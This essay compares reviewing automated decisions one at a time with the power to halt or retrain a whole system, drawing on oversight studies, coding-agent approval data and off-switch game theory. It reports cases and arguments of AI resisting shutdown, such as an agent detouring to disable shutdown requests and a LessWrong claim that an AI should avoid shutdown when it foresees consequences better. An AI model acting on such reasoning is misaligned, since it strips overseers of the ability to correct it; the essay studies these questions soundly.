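# Reviewing AI decisions one at a time versus the power to halt or retrain the system

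## Two kinds of human authority over an automated system

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Public agencies use such systems to decide benefit claims and flag suspected fraud, hospitals use them to read scans, and employers use them to score job applicants. Some of these systems use a model that inferred its rules from past examples, while others apply rules that a programmer wrote. Laws in Europe and North America call for human oversight of both kinds, often in the form of a person checking outputs one at a time. But an agency's managers, a regulator or a court can also act on the system as a whole by switching it off, finding out what is wrong with it and having it rebuilt.

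In case review, a person approves, changes or rejects one output of a system, before or after the output takes effect. System-level authority is an institution's power to suspend, investigate and modify a whole system. An overseer is a person or body that has either kind of authority.

### One agency, two jobs

Imagine a benefits agency whose model decides 10,000 claims a month. Twenty reviewers check 500 decisions each, which gives them about eighteen minutes a claim. A reviewer reads the model's decision and the reason given, looks through the claimant's documents, and approves or changes the decision. When a reviewer reverses a refusal, that claimant gets paid, but the model that decides the next claim hasn't changed.

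Now suppose the model has a fault. It compares the address on the claim with the address in the tax records and treats a mismatch as a sign of fraud, so it wrongly refuses some people who have just moved house. Four hundred of the month's claims come from recent movers. The model refuses 140 of them, and 100 of those refusals are mistakes. It also refuses 960 of the other 9,600 claims, and for simplicity we assume those refusals are all correct. An average reviewer therefore sees 55 refusals in the month, of which five are wrong, or about one every four working days. Each wrong refusal comes with a reason that is accurate as far as it goes, since the addresses do differ. A careful reviewer might still catch all five, but couldn't tell from those files that nineteen colleagues have five each.

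An analyst with the whole month's records can see that the model refuses 35% of people who have recently moved and 10% of everyone else. This is aggregate evidence, meaning evidence from many cases taken together. It does not identify the hundred bad refusals, or even establish that there are any, because recent movers might be ineligible more often.

| | Case reviewer | Body with system-level authority |
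|---|---|---|
| Question to settle | Should the agency pay this claim? | Should the model go on deciding claims, and in what form? |
| Evidence | One file, with the model's decision and reason | Refusal rates, differences between groups, complaints, appeals, the model's design and training data |
| Time | About eighteen minutes | Minutes for an emergency stop, months for an investigation |
| Who decides | One official, usually a junior one | Senior managers, a regulator, a minister or a court |
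| People affected | One claimant and their household | 10,000 claimants a month |
| Undoing it | An appeal can reverse the decision, if the claimant brings one | The agency can lift a halt or restore an old version, but late payments stay late |

A mistake in the system-level decision does much more harm than a mistake in a single case, even though having more evidence and time makes the decision look easier. If the agency switches the model off because of the movers, the 9,900 people whose claims it would have decided correctly may have to wait. Switching it off also doesn't help the hundred people it has already refused, whose files somebody still has to reopen.

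*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common classification of human oversight by the person's role: "in the loop" (approving each decision), "on the loop" (monitoring, and intervening in exceptions) or "over the loop" (setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance). People over the loop can oversee large numbers of decisions, but because they rely on aggregate evidence, they discover harm to individuals late. In the invented agency, all hundred movers have received their refusal letters before anyone can calculate the month's refusal rate.

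### Halting, investigating and modifying

System-level authority bundles together powers that call for quite different knowledge.

A halt takes a system out of use, temporarily or permanently. Whoever orders it needs reason to think that continuing is worse than stopping, which depends on what will do the work instead. They do not need to know the cause of the problem. The head of the agency could reasonably halt the model because of the gap between 35% and 10%, without having heard anything about addresses. Halts can also be partial. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a radiology example in which a hospital's clinical lead suspends an AI tool only for the conditions on which it has been failing. The agency's equivalent would be to take the 400 movers away from the model and have staff decide those claims by hand, twenty per reviewer. This would take far less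 work than a full halt, but the agency would first have to know where the fault lies.

An investigation needs access to the decision records, the code or training data, and the people who built the system. It also needs a way to tell right decisions from wrong ones without relying on the model. The agency's investigators would have to establish from tenancy agreements, employers' records or interviews which of the 140 refused movers were eligible. Without that, they could not distinguish a fault in the model from a real difference between movers and other people.

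Modification means changing how the system works, by retraining a model, rewriting a rule or returning to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version takes the least understanding, because people only need to know that the old version did better. More ambitious changes depend on why the system needs changing. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, lists three main reasons for changing the goal of an AI agent (a system that acts on its own to achieve something): the developers specified the goal wrongly, the system failed to learn a correctly specified goal, or the goal people want has changed. The same distinctions apply to the benefits model. If an official wrote the rule that a mismatched address means fraud, an official can delete it. If the model learned the pattern from old fraud cases, there is no rule to delete, so the agency needs different training data, and then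 tests to check that the retrained model does not rely on something else that changes when people move, such as a new phone number. If parliament has rewritten the residence rules, the model may be doing exactly what its builders intended, but it needs new instructions.

### Where researchers draw the line

The best-known critique of human oversight, Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), concerns the review of individual cases. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what those policies ask of them. A footnote defines "human oversight" as the judgment a person exercises just as an algorithm produces one particular prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk assessment algorithm that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. Green separates this from "more democratic and institutional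 approaches", such as people's councils and public task forces. Green proposes an institutional remedy, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm in public and win approval before using it. That approval is a decision about a whole system, although it comes before the system starts rather than after it has gone wrong.

Case review, as defined above, is slightly broader than Green's definition because it includes review after a decision. For example, an appeals officer who reviews a refusal six weeks later was not involved when the system made its prediction, but is still deciding one claim.

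Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people monitor a system as it runs and halt, modify or override single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people use evidence from many outputs over days or weeks to recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system, or to change the task, the staff or the organisation around it. For example, a designer watches for drift, the decay of a model's accuracy over time, and eventually retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

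Real-time oversight in this scheme is mostly case review. The other two layers divide system-level authority between the people who know how to change a system and the people who can require the change. This division is useful because either the knowledge or the authority can be missing. An engineer may see the fault but have no mandate to stop the system, while a compliance officer with the mandate may not know what to ask for.

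Scholars of online speech have drawn a similar distinction. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that regulators of social media platforms have concentrated on correcting individual errors, when the important decisions are the systemic ones that platforms make "upstream of any individual case". A review of the article in Jotwell points out that when a moderator takes a post down or puts it back up, the problems of training and institutional design remain.

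### Cases on the border

Some organisations give the two kinds of authority to different people. Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring process in which software scores recorded interviews. The hiring manager may ignore a score and assess the applicant independently, but only the technicians and the compliance officers may stop the scoring software.

In other cases, the same person holds both kinds of authority. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation, and to interrupt the whole system with a "stop" button or something similar. In another example from Gaube and colleagues, front-line air traffic controllers can override a recommended flight path and can also disable a malfunctioning system.

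A reviewer with a stop button is best understood as having two powers, to correct single decisions and to halt the system, but enough evidence only for the first. If the twenty reviewers in the benefits agency had such a button, pressing it would be a system-level act because it would change what happens to every later claimant, yet the reviewer would have seen only a handful of files. A reviewer who had caught five bad refusals in a month might reasonably wonder whether five was a lot.

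An auditor who samples single cases reads file by file, as a reviewer does, but for a different purpose. Suppose the agency has an auditor read 200 refusals picked at random from the month's 1,100. About eighteen of them should be wrong. The auditor wants to find an error rate and a pattern, and whether those particular claimants get their money is a separate matter. The sampling is therefore part of an investigation, but its quality depends on skill at case review. An auditor who starts each file with the model's stated reason may be swayed by it, just as a reviewer may.

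In these cases, the effect of the decision determines which kind of authority was used. If the decision leaves the system unchanged for the next claimant, it was case review, whoever made it. Job titles are a poor guide. Gaube and colleagues treat their layers as roles that one person can combine, and their radiologist overrides a faulty output and then reports the pattern to the people responsible for the system.

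### Automation bias and corrigibility

Much of the doubt about case review comes from research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should have raised questions. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it as over-reliance on automated recommendations. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* separates a weak form, in which people follow the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. For example, a reviewer shows the weak form by approving the refusal of a claimant who has moved without opening the tenancy agreement in the file, and the strong form by reading the agreement, seeing that the claimant moved in March, and still approving the refusal.

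Review can fail for reasons other than bias. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes Polish employment advisers who had the formal power to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories. They had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The briefing also covers the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. The Polish advisers could not use the authority they had over single cases, whereas Ofqual's advisers had no authority over the system, and reviewing individual grades more carefully would not have given them any.

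The difference between the two kinds of authority is directly relevant to corrigibility, a term from AI safety research for the property of an AI system that does not resist when its overseers shut it down or modify it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term in *Corrigibility* (2015). On their account, a corrigible system at least tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and ensures that any new agents it builds are also corrigible.

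A system that pursues almost any goal will do worse at it once somebody turns the system off or gives it a different goal, so it can resist without anything like a survival instinct. Hudson illustrates this with an agent that must cross a grid to reach a target. On the way it must pass a square that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. An agent whose only goal is to reach the target goes straight there and ignores any request. If the designers penalise ignoring requests, the agent's best plan is to detour to press the button first.

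The benefits model cannot do anything like this. Soares and colleagues wrote that once somebody had found a bug in an AI system of 2015, people could "simply stop the system" and change it however they liked, and the same is true of a model that only sorts claims. But they assumed that somebody had already found the bug, which is the hard part at the agency.

Developers now write corrigibility into their own rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude not to undermine legitimate overseers' ability to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down AI systems". Claude may object openly and decline projects it finds abhorrent, but it may not lie or sabotage to escape correction. The requirement also applies when a person stops a single action, so it partly covers case-by-case review, but retraining a model and pausing it entirely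 are system-level acts.

Corrigibility is worth having only if people use it well. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents it as an alternative to writing the whole of human morality into a machine. This leaves overseers to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the system, and change it for the better. The evidence that overseers have done badly, which a sceptic might cite against this approach, comes mostly from case review. Green's definition excludes institutional approaches, the EDPS limits its briefing to real-time oversight, and Gaube and colleagues, though they describe layers of oversight, write mainly about the real-time kind.

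Do poor results in case review give any reason to expect poor results from system-level authority? If twenty reviewers each miss the five bad refusals in their own caseload, how likely is it that the agency will also fail to halt or repair the model that produced all one hundred?

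## What studies of case review measured

Whether poor case review predicts poor use of the power to halt or retrain a system depends on the task researchers gave reviewers. In most studies of human oversight, one person reviewed one output, often with little time, and had no power over the system that produced it.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents that tell public bodies how people should oversee algorithms. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten are manuals, policies and court rulings about American risk scores for criminal defendants and for children who may be abused or neglected. Green sorted the documents by the kind of oversight they require.

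Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are serious. Fourteen policies emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses an algorithm in a high-impact case. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, as Washington State does for government decisions that involve facial recognition. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they call for reviewers who can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other evidence.

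Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what case review requires. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official sign whatever the computer produces. Letting people override an algorithm doesn't help if they do so in the wrong cases. American judges frequently overrode advice to release defendants, which kept more people in jail, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations of an algorithm's advice can make people trust the advice more even when it is wrong.

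Green also concludes that these policies cause harm by making officials and the public comfortable with bad algorithms and by shifting the blame for errors onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the city's police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green supports this conclusion with examples and court rulings, so it has been tested less than the claim about reviewers.

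Much of the research on reviewers is now old. In Green and Chen's 2019 experiments, people struggled to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, usually departed from the algorithm's advice at the wrong times, and showed racial bias in how they used it. They did better when they had to make a provisional decision before seeing the algorithm's. Green attributes the generally poor results to the fact that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, and that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one.

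### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game about repaying a loan, and the professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

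A group of 460 people chose without AI. Another 474 got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. In its January announcement of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

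Even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, these professionals chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. People who had been warned about the model, and who often ignored its advice, still made choices that leaned its way. This tendency is visible only across thousands of choices, so nobody could have detected it from their own twelve.

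The pay scheme limits what the result means, because it rewarded participants for picking productive applicants but not for being fair. Ordinary workplaces may have similar incentives, though. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right.

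### Approving what an AI agent does

The newest evidence comes from AI coding agents, which write and run programs for a user and ask permission before actions that could do damage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for a whole piece of work.

A 97% approval rate could reflect careful review, since most of the commands are presumably safe. To measure how many dangerous commands get through, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline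 "approval fatigue".

An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it let through, so having a person review what it allowed would have added very little. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in a test environment where nothing of their own was at risk. People guarding their own files might be more careful, though there is evidence that many are not. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it, for instance by naming a script without showing what the script would do.

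Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but 61% of this group still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of those who had not), and the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and the survey did not measure how many harmful actions they let through.

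Only a fifth of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did. The rest may have approved hundreds of actions without keeping any record that could reveal a pattern.

### Reviewers who caught the errors

The best evidence for case review comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condensed a family's public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the tool showed incorrect scores for some families. Most of the incorrect scores were close to the right ones, but some were far off.

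De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with staff decisions up to the end of 2017. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, staff sent an investigator to almost 60% of the families whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited and 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had picked out the right families.

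Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. The tool marked the highest-risk families for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating. They chose to investigate 66% of the marked families overall, and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake.

These workers had advantages that Anthropic's testers and the Commission's professionals lacked. De-Arteaga and colleagues point first to independent information. Staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. The professionals choosing between applicants saw only the facts the model had used and its grades. The hotline staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it, and they had time to do so. The tool also gave a number without a reason, which may have encouraged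 them to look for themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test these explanations separately, and they wondered whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

Hotline staff could tell that a particular family was at higher risk than its score implied without working out that the database was returning zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not credit them with finding this fault, but suggest that the staff might have spotted it if the tool had displayed the values it was using.

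*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in which only some child protection workers had an algorithm's support when deciding on investigations. Access to the algorithm cut children's hospital admissions for injury by 21%. The researchers also estimate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. These results are encouraging for case review as a working arrangement, but the trial did not measure how often workers noticed a wrong score.

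### Decisions that nobody tested

None of these studies tested a decision to suspend, investigate or change a system. The table lists the decision people faced in each of the main experiments and field studies, and how the researchers could tell a good decision from a bad one.

| Study | Decision tested | How researchers judged the decisions | Power over later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Which of two applicants to choose | Differences by gender and nationality across each group's choices | None |
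| Anthropic | Whether to allow a command | They had planted a dangerous one | Not tested |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Whether to investigate a family | Recalculated scores and investigators' findings | None |
| Grimon and Mills | Whether to investigate a family | Later hospital admissions, among other outcomes | None |

One experiment tested standing rules, which are closer to a system-level decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an automated check sent them. A third group set rules before the assistant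 started work, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

People who set general rules stopped about 40% of the excess actions, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action and 54% for those who had the automated check. The rule-setters stopped fewer mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them one at a time. They then approved two-thirds of the excess actions that came up. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the excess actions they covered.

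Yan's result is therefore mostly another result about case review, although it suggests that people with authority over future cases may be reluctant to use that authority. It supports little beyond that, for three reasons. Most people accepted some of the excess actions. For example, 30 of the 34 people who decided every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also assigned the later recruits only to the group that set rules, so the comparison was not fully random. Finally, that group made its rules before the assistant had done anything, whereas an agency considering a halt usually has a record of what has gone wrong.

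Users of real coding agents can set standing rules too, and many use them to reduce their oversight. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost any command without asking. The figure reflects how tedious the requests are more than how well those users would judge evidence that the agent was unsafe.

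In the Commission's experiment, the researchers changed the system themselves. They built the fair model by leaving out gender and nationality. The gender gap in people's choices disappeared, but the lending model's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5%. A bank would have to notice the discrimination, trace it to those inputs and accept the loss of accuracy. No participant in the experiment had to do any of these things.

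In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people a task that lies between checking cases and investigating a system. In four workshops, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check whether an AI had graded 82 student test answers correctly, which left less than 15 seconds for each answer. Many checked the tests one by one anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as working out where the AI was strong or weak and looking there for undeserved marks. An investigator would work in much the same way, but Faas and colleagues were studying how to design the work and did not report whether this approach found more errors.

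### What the EDPS asks of case review

European guidance reflects much of the evidence that reviewers often miss errors. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the briefing that covers the Polish employment advisers, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge an output, the freedom to disagree with it, and intentions that suit the job. To meet these conditions, the EDPS asks organisations to allow enough time for review, train staff on examples of the system's failures, and have outside auditors examine the reviewers as well as the software. One such audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Like Anthropic's 97%, that figure alone does not show how many bad recommendations were accepted.

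The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, turns this advice into items EU institutions can use to assess themselves. Reviewers should have a maximum workload per shift, no other duties while they review, and "cool-down" periods if their decisions are high-stakes or distressing. The institution should sometimes test how well reviewers decide without the system. It should also plant errors, as Anthropic did, and record how quickly and accurately reviewers respond.

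For decisions with legal or other serious effects, the checklist calls for at least two people to review each case independently. How much this helps depends on why reviewers miss errors. Anthropic's testers had a 13.6% chance of catching an error. If two reviewers each have that chance and their lapses are unrelated, at least one will catch the error about 25% of the time, which is better but still poor. If they share a blind spot, meaning a fault that every reviewer misses for the same reason, the second reviewer adds nothing. In the imaginary benefits agency, a second reviewer would read the same accurate statement that the claimant's addresses don't match, and might well find it just as convincing.

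In its checklist, the EDPS treats a frequent need for human correction as a sign that the system is defective and should not be used until someone has dealt with the risks. It also asks institutions to give reviewers "stop-the-line" authority, letting them halt the whole system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systemic problem. The checklist sets no threshold for using that authority. The EDPS does ask institutions to record and analyse every override and to audit a sample of decisions, giving 10% as an example. Those records could help a reviewer find out whether colleagues were correcting the same mistake.

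## The case that failed review predicts failed correction

The managers, regulators and judges who could halt a bad system are people too, so they may share the weaknesses of the reviewers who approve its bad decisions. If they do, the studies of case review are also evidence against relying on system-level authority. This version of the argument is reconstructed from points that several authors make separately, most of them about advanced AI.

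### Causes that might carry over

Reviewers do badly when most of what they know about a case comes from the system. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had heard the call themselves, which may be why they caught wrong risk scores, but an institution often has no such independent source. In *Human Control*, a mathematical study of when people can reliably shut an AI system down, Carey and Everitt (2023) worry chiefly that a powerful system would avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a system might also just have more information than its overseers, because it computes faster and has more sensors. The operator of a benefits model can deceive overseers even though the model itself does not. Australian officials, for example, misled the country's Ombudsman about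 Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments.

Officials may also defer to a system because somebody else is checking it. Green argued that rules requiring human review make officials comfortable with algorithms they should have rejected. The reviewers may assume that their managers wouldn't have bought a bad model.

People may also lack the expertise to judge when to shut a system down. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Something may be wrong with the car's driving, but a toddler could hardly work out what. A reader commenting on *against corrigibility 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the point to everybody, arguing that an AI should avoid a shutdown if it can foresee the side effects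 far better than people can.

Stopping a system can also do a lot of harm. Carey and Everitt note that a system can escape shutdown by becoming indispensable, and that abruptly switching off one that runs an electricity network may be dangerous. The imaginary benefits agency would face a milder form of this problem if it stopped its model, though not if a reviewer reversed one refusal. If deciding a claim from scratch takes 45 minutes, its twenty reviewers could handle 4,000 claims a month without the model, leaving 6,000 claimants waiting.

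Finally, a whole system may be harder to judge than one output. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *corrigibility scales to value alignment* argues that as an AI's actions become more complex, so do its errors, and that people should expect some of them to stay hidden until the system is doing more. The agency's reviewer only has to get one claim right, but its head has to compare thousands of the model's decisions with the ones staff would make in its place, most of which nobody has made.

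These points are plausible, but none of these authors measured how well institutions use the power to halt a system. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised a simple game to study when a machine has reason to let a person switch it off, and this game makes the argument more precise.

### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a machine and a human overseer. The machine's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain how good its proposed action would be. It moves first and has three options:

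- It can act at once, bypassing the human.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or switches the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting unchecked is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, which is better than switching off. If the overseer can always tell a good action from a bad one, waiting is better still. Only a good action goes ahead, so the average value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The improvement of 4 is the expected loss that the overseer prevents.

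Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the overseer always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the machine's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. They compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information cannot lower the expected value of a decision, because the overseer's choice is information about whether the action is good.

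If the overseer errs with probability e in either direction, a good action gets through with probability 1 − e and contributes 8(1 − e) to the average. A bad action gets through with probability e and contributes −4e. Waiting is therefore worth 8 − 12e, which falls below 4 once e exceeds one third. Above that error rate, the human gets better results from a machine that ignores them. If the overseer decides by tossing a coin (e = 0.5), waiting is worth only 2.

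The formula assumes that the overseer makes both kinds of mistake equally often, so it doesn't show that reviewers who miss most errors, as Anthropic's testers did, are worse than no reviewers. If the overseer wrongly vetoes a share f of good actions and wrongly allows a share m of bad ones, waiting is worth 8(1 − f) − 4m.

| Overseer | Good actions vetoed | Bad actions allowed | Value of waiting |
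|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Errs a fifth of the time | 20% | 20% | 5.6 |
| Catches 13.6% of bad actions, vetoes no good ones | 0% | 86.4% | 4.5 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |

An overseer who approves everything gets the same result as no overseer. Automation bias alone can therefore make waiting pointless in this game, but not worse than acting. The harm comes from vetoing good actions. An overseer who catches bad actions at the testers' rate of 13.6% makes the result worse only if they also veto more than about 7% of the good ones. American judges who override a risk score to keep low-risk defendants in jail are a better example of harmful oversight than testers who click "approve".

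Real overseers probably make more mistakes when the stakes are low, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse such an overseer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human error and any beliefs the machine might have, and proves that the machine's best choice depends on only five statistics.

The game also assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the payoff. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing that the main results need this assumption. In the example, an overseer who never wrongly vetoes an action but catches only 13.6% of the bad ones adds about 0.5 to the expected payoff, so acting unchecked would be better if the delay lowered the payoff by more than that.

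### An overseer who knows less than the machine

Suppose the machine improves, so that only 5% of its proposed actions are harmful. Letting it act unchecked is now worth 8.5, and a perfect overseer raises this to 9.5. An overseer who errs with probability e achieves 9.5 − 10.5e, which is below 8.5 once e exceeds about 9.5%. An overseer who is wrong 20% of the time was useful before, but the same error rate now makes the result worse than having no overseer.

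The objection is that the right to correct a machine loses value as overseers fall behind it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives a formula for the case where the machine's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting is the best choice only if the absolute value of μ is at most σ²/(2β), where β measures how error-prone the overseer is. If σ halves while μ stays the same, the largest β at which waiting is still the best choice falls to a quarter of what it was.

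Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, reach a similar conclusion for a robot that gradually learns what its owner wants from the owner's orders. Once it has learned enough, it gets better results by sometimes disobeying, and the advantage is eventually larger for owners whose orders are worse. Blind obedience is optimal only if the owner never gives a bad order.

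In the extreme case, where the overseer has no information that the machine lacks, Garber and colleagues prove that the machine never needs to wait, even if the overseer reasons perfectly. But an overseer with less information than the machine can still have some that the machine lacks. In their example, an AI assistant has obtained code for deleting a user's files. The assistant can see whether the code suits the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version is installed. Each combination of code and installed version is equally likely.

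| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | +5 |

On its own, the assistant can average at most 0.5. If it always asks, the user, who cannot see the code, should approve only when the new version is installed, for an average of 1. The best plan, which averages 1.75, is for the assistant to run old-version code immediately, which can lose at most 1, and to ask about new-version code, which could crash the computer. The user's knowledge of which version is installed therefore more than triples the average the assistant could achieve alone, although the best plan still bypasses the user half the time.

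An agency's overseers may be in a similar position. The model can have far more data than anyone at the agency but may still lack the complaints from people who have just moved house. However, Garber and colleagues construct cases where giving overseers more information makes the machine's best plan less deferential to them.

All of these results depend on the machine's beliefs being sound. Suppose the improved machine estimates a 5% chance of harm when the real chance is 50%. By its own calculation, it should ignore an overseer who errs a fifth of the time. But acting unchecked would be worth −5 on average, while waiting for the overseer would be worth 2. Milli and colleagues find the same danger in their model. If a robot's model of its owner's preferences leaves out something the owner cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. They recommend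 that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

Uncertainty doesn't fully protect against this. On the reference site Arbital, Soares and colleagues describe an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It considers only two hypotheses, that a certain opiate does this best or that a certain stimulant does. It starts giving people the opiate. When they resist, it takes this as evidence for the stimulant and switches drugs, but it still resists when its programmers try to turn it off. The AI is uncertain and learns from what people do, but its designers didn't include the truth among the hypotheses it considers.

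A reply to the LessWrong reader who opposed shutdown argues that people need to be able to switch off a faulty AI and find the fault, even if the AI predicts that switching it off will cause a plague of giant moon frogs. The objection about overseers falling behind is therefore strongest when people have good independent reasons to trust the machine's estimates. An institution that is considering a halt usually has some reason to doubt them. But that doubt doesn't make the institution any better at judging the system, so the sceptic still has a case.

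### A veto over one action

The main reply to the sceptic starts with the human's role in the game, which is case review despite the game's name. The machine proposes one action, the human allows or vetoes it, and a veto ends the game. Nobody asks why the machine proposed a bad action or changes its goal or beliefs, and no later version returns with a better proposal. A developer who refuses a coding agent permission to run a dangerous command is doing almost exactly what the human in the game does.

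Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intended their game as a toy model for many situations, like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suggest that the two players could even represent the human race and all its AI systems. The algebra still works if the proposed action is "go on deciding claims for another year" and the off switch halts the system. With the same payoffs, the value of oversight is still 8 − 12e, but e is now the probability that the agency halts a good model or keeps a bad one.

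Nobody can take that number from a study of case review. The formula shows how much an error rate matters once it is known, but it gives no reason to expect a person's error rate on single outputs to match an institution's error rate on whole systems. The sceptic needs the argument from shared causes to connect the two.

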